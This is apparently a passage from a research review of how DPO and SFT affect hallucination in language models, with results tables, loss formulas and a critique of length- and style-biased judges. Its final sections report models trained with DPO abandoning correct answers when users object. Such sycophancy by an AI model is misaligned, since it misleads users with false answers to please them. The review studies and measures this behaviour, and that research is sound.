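| Model and task | SFT | DPO, ranked by FActScore | DPO, ranked by confidence |
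|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8 | 81.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama-1, medical | 63.0 | 70.7 | 64.2 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| Llama-2, medical | 63.5 | 78.3 | 70.4 |

With FActScore rankings, DPO cut the false claims in Llama-1's biographies from an average of 12.2 to 3.8, while true claims rose slightly, from 13.8 to 14.8. Human fact-checkers also found that accuracy rose, from 58 to 85 per cent. The confidence rankings worked nearly as well on biographies, although true claims fell to 10.6. Their success suggests that the model already had some information about which of its claims were doubtful, and that DPO taught it to use that information.

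Tian and colleagues trained the SFT model on all the sampled answers, true or false, and then applied DPO. So they showed that the ranking was useful, but not that SFT on the most truthful answers would have done worse than DPO.

### One loss, opposite effects

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried to improve on this with better chosen answers. Giving the pretrained Llama-2 7B model relevant documents while it wrote biographies, a technique called retrieval, raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model, without documents, on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183. The claim counts are averages per biography.

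| Training | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based over own biographies | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

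SFT on the more factual biographies made the model less factual than SFT on its own, but only by 2.2 points, which could be chance with 183 people. The two DPO runs differ by 18.1 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Both used the same loss, yet one raised the score and the other cut it by well over a third, so the difference must come from the data.

The counts fit the idea that the model learned to guess. After DPO on the retrieval-based pairs, it made 47.6 claims per biography instead of 36.4, and fewer of them were true. Copying the length of the chosen biographies can't alone explain the increase, since the model made only 34.5 claims per biography when it had documents. It seems to have learned to write as if it had documents and then overdone it, as DPO often exaggerates a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses.

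Lin and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on general instructions. DPO on pairs ranked for helpfulness lowered the model's FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 42.3, while DPO on pairs ranked for factuality raised it to 47.1. The helpfulness pairs made the biographies about a fifth longer and raised the average number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0 and true claims from 21.1 to 24.6. On 241 factual questions from AlpacaEval, DPO on the helpfulness pairs improved FActScore by three points. Training on preferences for helpful answers therefore doesn't always increase the rate of hallucination, although it can increase the number of false statements.

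The final recipe, also called FLAME, used the model's own answers to factual prompts for SFT and both kinds of pairs for DPO. It scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for the standard pipeline, and was about as helpful.

### Unfamiliar facts or mismatched sources?

Lin and colleagues blame the unfamiliar facts in the retrieval-based answers. But the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs also came from different sources, as they did in the earlier experiment that paired new GPT-4-turbo answers with the model's own. DPO may therefore have taught the model to tell the sources apart instead.

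Experiments in *Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) help to separate the two explanations. GPT-4 wrote roughly 181,000 short Chinese questions from popular encyclopaedia entries, each with a standard answer and three wrong ones. FactualBench, the test set, contains 3,462 of these questions. The table shows results for Baichuan1-Chat, with the average change over FactualBench and five other tests in the last column.

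| Training | FactualBench | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | |
| SFT on its own correct answers | 51.3 | +1.3 |
| SFT on the standard answers | 55.9 | −10.2 |
| SFT on answers written with the encyclopaedia text | 55.6 | −5.7 |
| DPO, own correct over own incorrect answers | 58.3 | +5.0 |
| DPO, standard over GPT-4's wrong answers | 49.1 | −1.4 |
| DPO, standard over own answers | 5.4 | −21.6 |
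| DPO, answers written with the encyclopaedia text over own answers | 18.2 | −13.7 |

DPO with the standard answers as chosen scored 49.1 when GPT-4 had also written the rejected answers, and 5.4 when the model had written them itself. The chosen answers contain the same facts in both runs, so unfamiliar facts can't explain the drop. The mismatch between the sources of the chosen and rejected answers explains it much better. The standard answers were concise, so DPO could probably lower its loss by moving away from the model's usual style.

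SFT on the standard answers improved results on FactualBench, although it did a lot of harm elsewhere. The improvement is also evidence against the claim that outside facts encourage guessing, but it is weak evidence. The questions came from entries with at least half a million views, so most of the facts were probably in the model's pretraining data. Biographies of obscure people might give a different result.

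Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found the same kind of failure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one run, the model wrote the chosen answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it. Training on these pairs lowered the share of accurate sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%. Across 177 test questions, the number of accurate sentences rose from 461 to 877, but the number of inaccurate ones rose more, from 476 to 1,347.

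Their version of DPO ignored inaccurate sentences in the chosen answers, so errors in those answers are unlikely to have caused the harm. Gu and colleagues suggest that the difference in prompts was responsible. Unfamiliar facts could also have contributed. Either way, the safer choice is to have the model write both answers under the same conditions.

### DPO against SFT on a model's own answers

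Zhang and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on answers sampled from the model, which Tian and colleagues had not done. They sampled eight answers to each question and checked them against the standard answer. DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and SFT used only the correct ones.

Baichuan1-Chat scored 51.3 on FactualBench after SFT on one correct answer per question, and 52.4 after SFT on all the correct answers. After DPO it scored 58.3. The standard error is about 0.8 points, so DPO's lead is too large to be chance. The amount of data doesn't explain the lead either, because the model still scored 57.4 after DPO on only 24,000 of the 178,000 training questions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 56.3 before training, 55.4 after SFT, and 58.8 after DPO.

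When the model got a question wrong at its normal settings, it often answered correctly at least once in eight more varied attempts. It could therefore produce the right answer, but a wrong one was often more probable. DPO may have done better because it also lowered the probability of the specific wrong answer that competed with the right one. Adding SFT didn't help. Baichuan1-Chat scored 57.2 with an SFT term added to the DPO loss, and 54.7 with SFT run before DPO.

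### Scoring sentences instead of whole answers

A short answer to a factual question is usually either right or wrong, but a long one mixes true and false sentences. DPO treats each answer as a whole, so it also pushes up the errors in the chosen answer and pushes down the true sentences in the rejected one. Mask-DPO removes these unwanted pushes. A separate model labels each sentence, and the loss becomes

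Mask-DPO loss = −log σ( β × [Δ_true(c) − Δ_false(r)] )

where Δ_true(c) is the shift in log-probability summed over the true sentences of the chosen answer, and Δ_false(r) is the shift summed over the false sentences of the rejected answer.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the model's own answers to about 8,000 questions. The share of accurate sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with Mask-DPO. Ordinary DPO reduced the number of inaccurate sentences from 476 to 206, but it also slightly reduced the number of accurate ones. Mask-DPO reduced inaccurate sentences to 161 and increased accurate ones from 461 to 548.

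The same model labelled the training sentences and scored the test, so these gains may be inflated. On the same questions, FActScore rose only from 19.4 to 23.4 with DPO and to 25.6 with Mask-DPO. On biographies, which were not in the training data, Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.3 to 39.4. Part of that gain came from making fewer claims, since true claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2 and false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2.

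It's hard to credit Mask-DPO's improvement over ordinary DPO to the loss or the data alone, because its loss needs sentence labels, and a loss that treats each answer as a whole can't use them. The choice of questions also mattered. With 2,682 training questions, Mask-DPO scored 69.0 when each question was on a different topic, and 65.0 when there were three on each of 894 topics.

### Correcting labels and changing the loss

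People and judge models may prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) studied what DPO does with such preferences. They started from the Skywork preference dataset, had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated, and added false versions of true answers to reach 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini also rated the results out of 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers rated below 5.

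Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate for five of the seven models, including Qwen2-7B, whose rate rose from 0.182 to 0.238. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 0.424 to 0.302. All the rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, only the increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are larger than we would expect from chance. The researchers balanced the dataset across combinations of true and false answers, so it may contain more pairs with a false chosen answer than ordinary preference data.

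Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes. One alters the labels. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. The other alters the loss:

F-DPO loss = −log σ( β × [Δ(c) − Δ(r) − λ × d] )

Here d is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. The researchers set λ to 100, so a pair with d = 1 needs a much wider margin before its loss becomes small. The table gives hallucination rates for each change alone and for both together.

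| Model | Start | Standard DPO | Labels swapped | New loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |

Compared with standard DPO, swapping labels lowers the hallucination rate by 3.7 percentage points on average, the new loss lowers it by 7.0, and both together lower it by 12.1. The larger drop from the new loss may not come from the loss alone, because the new loss also uses the factuality labels and changes which pairs the model learns from.

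At β = 0.1 and λ = 100, a pair with a true chosen answer and a false rejected one starts with a gradient weight of almost 1, instead of the usual 0.5. If the labels aren't swapped, a pair in the wrong order has d = −1 and a starting weight of about 0.00005. The new loss therefore removes the mislabelled pairs almost completely, even in the runs meant to leave the data unchanged. A simpler control would be to delete those pairs, repeat the useful ones, and train with ordinary DPO.

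F-DPO didn't help every model. Gemma-2-2B's rate was 0.098 before training and 0.116 after F-DPO, although standard DPO was worse still at 0.142.

Chaduvula and colleagues included SFT in a separate test on Qwen2.5-14B, using the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The model scored 50.0 per cent before training, 47.2 after standard DPO and 58.5 after F-DPO. SFT lowered the score to 37.1, and to 39.3 even when the training answers were selected to be factually correct.

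### Why SFT won in code completion

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* compares SFT with DPO and ORPO on models that fill a gap in a program, as an editor's autocomplete does. The chosen answer is the code the developer wrote. The rejected answer is the same code after a strong model, such as GPT-5.4, made a plausible but false change to it, like inventing a method name or importing a package that doesn't exist. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the same 100,000 pairs and tested them on 1,950 problems from Delulu, a benchmark for this kind of hallucination.

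The table gives exact-match scores. For the "trimmed" scores, the researchers cut each completion to the same number of lines as the developer's code.

| Training | 3B | 3B, trimmed | 7B | 7B, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 52.0 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| SFT on chosen code | 58.7 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

The scores for SFT and ORPO are within a point of each other, which is about the size of the standard error. DPO left both models far worse than they were before training.

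The paper credits SFT's success partly to "hard negatives", rejected answers that are difficult to tell from correct code. But rejected answers could help SFT only if the researchers used them to select difficult problems, which they did not do for the main dataset. In a separate experiment with 5,000 examples, training on the most difficult problems gave a score of 37.7, compared with 32.7 for the easiest. With 16,589 examples, the difference was less than a point, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a result based on 100,000 examples.

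The other explanation, that DPO did not teach the models where to stop, explains little of the gap to SFT. Trimming raises DPO's score by 1.6 points for the larger model and 3.6 for the smaller one, while the gaps to SFT are 37.5 and 45.4 points. The DPO models did write too much. For the larger one, trimming raised the average similarity to the developer's code from 0.36 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the untrained model reached 0.77 after trimming, so much of the DPO model's text left after trimming was also wrong.

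The form of the pairs may explain both problems. Suppose the chosen code is `client.fetchUser(id)` and the rejected code is `client.loadUser(id)`. The opening `client.` has the same probability in both, so it cancels out of the DPO loss, and the loss does not stop it from becoming less likely. Both answers also end right after the call. DPO raises the probability of stopping after the chosen code and lowers it after the rejected code, and these effects probably largely cancel. SFT, by contrast, trains the opening and the ending on every example.

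Such similar answers could also cause likelihood displacement, although the paper doesn't report whether the chosen code became less probable. ORPO's SFT term would protect against all of these problems, so its tie with SFT may mean that this term produced most of ORPO's effect.

Poor settings are another possible explanation. The paper reports no β and no tuning for DPO, and lists only four completed DPO and ORPO runs, enough for one run of each loss at each size. DPO did help the smaller model on 127 Python problems with gaps of random length, where it scored 47.2 after DPO and 41.7 both before training and after SFT. Running DPO with an SFT term, and ORPO without one, would show whether the SFT term explains the difference.

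### Images and medicine

A vision-language model answers questions about images, and often hallucinates by describing objects that aren't there. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with SFT on such models, using the same 20,000 preference pairs for both. In one set-up, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on questions about charts and text in images, and by 2.4 points on other questions that depend on visual detail. On questions that depend more on general knowledge, the difference was about 0.3 points. DPO with 3,000 pairs also scored higher overall (60.4) than SFT with 40,000 examples (59.5).

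These tests measure correct answers about images, so they are only indirect evidence on hallucination. But DPO's advantage went beyond wording. Song and colleagues detached the part of the model that processes images and tested it on image classification, where it was up to two points more accurate after DPO than after SFT.

SFT can also prepare a model for DPO. The method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) first uses SFT on correct answers and on answers that GPT-4V has revised, so that the chosen answers in DPO resemble what the model would write. Without this step, the results were almost identical to those of earlier DPO methods. This is consistent with the harm that mismatched sources cause in text models.

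The choice of pairs also affects hallucination in answers about images. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, kept the standard DPO loss and changed how they built the pairs. They gave the model a list of objects that were probably in the image, sampled several descriptions, and had a judge choose the most and least accurate. On a test for invented objects, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers with a hallucination fell from 51.3 to 4.0 per cent. With earlier DPO methods, the share was between 5.3 and 39.0 per cent, but some of them also changed the loss or other parts of training. The comparison has no SFT run.

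In medicine, the experiment by Tian and colleagues comes closest to a comparison with SFT. According to *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), better pairs are hard to collect because few experts are available to label them and privacy rules limit the data. DPO may also do little for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. When *MedLLM* (2026) applied it to a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters, the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers widened sharply, but accuracy changed little.

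## Do the gains reflect accuracy or style?

The gains partly reflect style. DPO tends to make answers longer, and the judge models behind many published scores give more weight to length and polish than to factual errors. On tests with fixed correct answers, a model can also gain points by writing answers in the format the scoring program recognises. These effects don't account for all of DPO's gains, but they are large enough to change which training method looks better.

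### How DPO makes answers longer

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, on two datasets in which people had slightly favoured longer answers. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarisation data. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β made the answers even longer, which is consistent with the minimiser formula.

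Park and colleagues also examined the score β × Δ(y), which DPO implicitly gives to every answer. The score had little or no correlation with length among answers in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in the score among answers that the trained models wrote. The bias towards length therefore appeared mainly in text unlike the training data.

Their remedy adds a length term to the loss:

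loss = −log σ( β × [Δ(c) − Δ(r)] + α × [length(c) − length(r)] )

With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5 if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. Pairs in which the longer answer won therefore have less influence on training.

In one dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, the answers grew longer but the win rate didn't improve. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and finished higher, with answers about half as long.

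Longer answers did not account for the whole gain. When Park and colleagues compared runs whose answers had the same average length, those with a low β and the length term had win rates up to 20 per cent higher than ordinary DPO with a high β. GPT-4 judged the answers, and both sides used preference training, so the comparison shows only that DPO can improve something besides length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports better results from a modified DPO loss, with answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter.

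### What length-controlled scoring corrects

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and calculate the predicted win rate.

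To test the correction, they asked models to be either concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model and score | Concise | No request | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 preview, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction removes much, but not all, of the effect of length. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its corrected score by 5.0 points without any training. That is about the size of the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on the larger Llama model in the previous comparisons. Some of the extra detail may have made the answers better.

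The correction also leaves other biases in place. Dubois and colleagues mention that judges can favour lists and their own outputs. A judge's preference for its own outputs could help any model trained on answers from the judge's model family, whichever loss it uses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate how length affects its win rate, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a DPO model almost always writes long answers, its corrected score may be unreliable.

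### How judges treat factual errors

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made several altered versions of the answers from a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO. They scored each version on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13 per cent. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63 per cent, and making their tone sarcastic by 96 per cent.

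Compression can remove useful content, so that penalty is partly fair. The small penalty for false statements is more worrying, because a model could become noticeably less accurate and still gain on such a test if its style improved. When Feuer and colleagues asked four judges for separate ratings of style, correctness and other qualities, the style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness. The same judge gave all the ratings for an answer, so a good overall impression may have raised each of them. These judges also date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may catch more errors.

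### Answers that the scoring program can't read

Tests with known answers don't need a judge, but their scores still depend on the format of the answers. Blank and colleagues ran MMLU on many versions of Olmo 3 7B, allowing 16 tokens for each answer and marking an answer wrong if a program could not find a letter from A to D in it. The last column below shows the number of correct answers divided by the number in which the program found a letter.

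| Training after the first round of SFT | Correct (%) | Unreadable (%) | Correct among readable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 1.9 | 57.4 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 58.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 0.3 | 57.6 |
| APO-down | 52.4 | 12.3 | 59.8 |
| DPO, Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 21.3 | 50.0 |

DPO's measured gain is 1.2 points overall but only about 0.3 among readable answers, which is less than the standard error. APO-down has the highest accuracy among readable answers, even though it seems to harm the model overall. The last column isn't a fair ranking either, because the unreadable answers may belong to harder or easier questions than average. Most of the unreadable answers were wordy and ran out of tokens.

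GSM8K has the same problem, as Li's strict and lenient scores showed. But in mathematics, format is harder to separate from ability, because a model that writes out its working also tends to make fewer mistakes.

### Dividing a fixed data budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how best to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training. They counted one SFT answer or one preference pair as one example, and varied the total from 100 to 20,000. Their main runs started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, before any SFT. The four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics.

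With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more examples, some SFT followed by a larger share of preference pairs usually did better. On three of the tasks, including mathematics, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. On mathematics, though, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. GPT-4o judged summarisation and helpfulness, so style may have contributed more to the gains on those tasks.

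The lower cost of labelling preference pairs strengthens the case for them. Using GPT-4o, the researchers spent about 0.23 cents to write each SFT answer for mathematics and 0.11 cents to label each pair, so the same money bought about twice as many pairs as SFT answers. SFT had an advantage only when the budget was small or an SFT answer cost much less than a preference label.

On mathematics, applying DPO directly to the base model without any SFT improved results only modestly. Using less than 10 per cent of the budget for SFT first improved performance by 15 to 20 per cent on benchmarks such as GSM8K. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each of several models. The base model often gave an answer with no working. For a problem whose answer is 104 dollars, it said only that the boots cost 200. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model wrote more steps, but they often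 rambled and didn't follow the requested format. With 1,000 SFT examples and 9,000 pairs, it wrote focused solutions about as long as those in the training data.

The researchers' explanation is that step-by-step solutions are too far from the base model's normal behaviour, and DPO penalises such large changes. Lowering β, which weakens that penalty, helped slightly. The pairs may also have contributed, because both answers in each pair came from a Llama model that had already learned the format from 1,000 SFT examples. Many pairs therefore probably had the format in both answers, so it would largely cancel out of the loss, as in code completion.

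However, format decided the preference in some pairs. GPT-4o scored solutions from 1 to 5, giving a correct solution 5 if its format was perfect and 4 if it was not, and a wrong solution 3 or 2 on the same basis. DPO could therefore learn to prefer the format from pairs in which both solutions were right or both were wrong, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

This study can help people decide how to spend a budget, but it can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers, the eight-billion-parameter Llama wrote the preference pairs, and the two sets used different prompts.

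### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The test therefore also measures whether answers are informative. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21 per cent.

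In the multiple-choice version, the model assigns probabilities to true and false reference answers instead of writing its own. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability. Suppose the true answers to a question have a combined probability of 0.002 and the false ones 0.003, for a score of 40 per cent. If training makes cautious wording more likely, and this doubles the probability of the true answers but leaves that of the false ones unchanged, the score rises to 57 per cent even if the model has learned no new facts.

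*HalluLens* (2025) describes another multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which counts only whether the most probable answer is true, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. Answer format can also affect these scores. *TriEval* (2026) asked for a single letter and marked a Claude model wrong for giving the correct letter in a full sentence.

A gain on TruthfulQA can still be useful, because a model that stops repeating a superstition gives better answers even if it already had the correct information. But TruthfulQA is a poor measure of how much factual knowledge a model has. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), is closer to a test of knowledge, with 4,326 short questions that each have one correct answer. The distinction matters here because Ivison and colleagues found that preference training barely changed factual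 knowledge.

### Why the measure affects which cause gets the credit

In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, SFT on the chosen answers reproduced nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 but none of it on MMLU. A researcher would therefore credit the chosen answers if they used only AlpacaEval 2, but the rejected answers or the loss if they used only MMLU. This is also evidence that DPO's advantage over SFT is not all style, since SFT nearly matched DPO on the test most sensitive to style.

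Length can shift the credit in the other direction. SFT on the chosen answers should teach a model to write answers of about the same length, while DPO can make them much longer. A raw win rate would then favour DPO even if the two models' answers were equally accurate, and the loss would get credit for a gain that came partly from length.

Feuer and colleagues compared many public post-training methods on 19 tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. Judges' preferences did not correlate with results on these tests. The amount of SFT data and the variety of prompts were the best predictors of improvement. These findings suggest that judge-based tests can overstate the preference stage's importance for accuracy. They don't show that preference losses are ineffective, because the comparison didn't hold the data fixed across losses.

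### How neutral pairs can teach sycophancy

In the study of sycophancy in Olmo 3 discussed earlier, Blank and colleagues (August 2026) used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model had answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. The table shows how often the model then switched to a wrong answer.

| Training after the first round of SFT | Switched to a wrong answer (%) |
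|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen answers, all data | 21.3 |
| DPO, all data | 31.6 |
| DPO, judged pairs only | 21.1 |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 38.1 |
| DPO, Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6 |

The 35 per cent given earlier for the fifth row comes from the paper's main text, and its difference from the table's figure doesn't affect the comparison. Pairs from the strong and weak Qwen models raised sycophancy by about three times as much as judged pairs did. Ordinary MMLU accuracy barely changed after DPO, so a standard accuracy test would not have detected the rise in sycophancy.

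The SFT control raised the rate by 8.8 points and DPO on the full pairs raised it by 19.1, so the chosen answers can explain up to 46 per cent of DPO's increase. The rest depends on the rejected answers and a loss that uses them. The SFT run used five times DPO's learning rate, so the exact share is uncertain.

Hardly anything in the data looks like sycophancy. Only 4 per cent of the examples are multi-turn conversations. The researchers found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of these showed the model giving up a correct answer. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was chosen just 10.6 per cent of the time, so the visible examples should have made the model less sycophantic.

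The explanation is that Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B gave way to objections in 13.6 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-0.6B in only 0.6 per cent. As with formatting in two-model pairs, DPO can learn any consistent difference between the models' answers, however small. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 51 per cent of the chosen answers and 49 per cent of the rejected ones. A reader would not notice this in a single pair, but across 125,000 pairs the difference is ten times its standard error. Learning many such habits can move the student towards the larger model's general behaviour, including how it reacts to objections that never appear in the data.

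Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairings of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models are often more sycophantic, so size could have produced some of this correlation. In the OLMo 2 family, however, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and DPO raised the trained model's rate to 17.9 per cent when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers but left it at 11.9 per cent when the larger one did.

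Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the signal is spread across the dataset. The choice of models used to produce the pairs matters more. On Tülu-3-8B, DPO with the original judged pairs lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4 to 7.0 per cent, while DPO with pairs from the two Qwen3 models raised it to 27.0 per cent. Both runs used the same loss, so the data determined whether the model became more or less sycophantic.

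Whether DPO appears to do any harm also depends on how the objection is worded. When the user named a specific wrong option, the Olmo SFT model already gave way 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96.7 per cent after DPO. A test using only these objections would have shown no increase.

### What 150 prompts can detect

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, published in September 2026, had experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law write SFT answers and build preference pairs. Three senior experts then compared the trained models on 150 prompts, 50 from each of their teams. The model trained on the new SFT answers won 51.3 per cent of judgements, and the baseline won 14.4 per cent. Its answers were more than twice as long as the baseline's, and longer answers won more often, so length may explain part of that gain.

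Adding the new preference pairs had a much smaller effect. The model with the pairs won 28.0 per cent of judgements, the model without them won 20.9 per cent, and the rest were ties or joint failures. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Length can't explain the difference, because the two models' answers averaged 335 and 340 words.

All three models, including the one named "SFT-Only", were trained with DPO on about 190,000 other pairs, and the comparison tests only what 5,386 new pairs add. The new pairs are less than 3 per cent of the preference data, so even useful pairs might have had little effect.

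The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If all 150 prompts produced a clear winner, the study's one-sided test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true split of about 60 to 40. With 50 clear winners, the split would need to be about 68 to 32 for the same chance of detection. But a quarter of the prompts had no majority verdict, and many others were ties. The three experts agreed on individual prompts barely more often than would be expected by chance.

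When the experts picked a winner, their judgements split 57 to 43. With 50 clear winners, the test would miss a true split of that size about three times in four. Detecting it reliably would take about 290 prompts with a clear winner. Since the experts picked a winner in only about half of their judgements, a new study would probably need at least 600 prompts.
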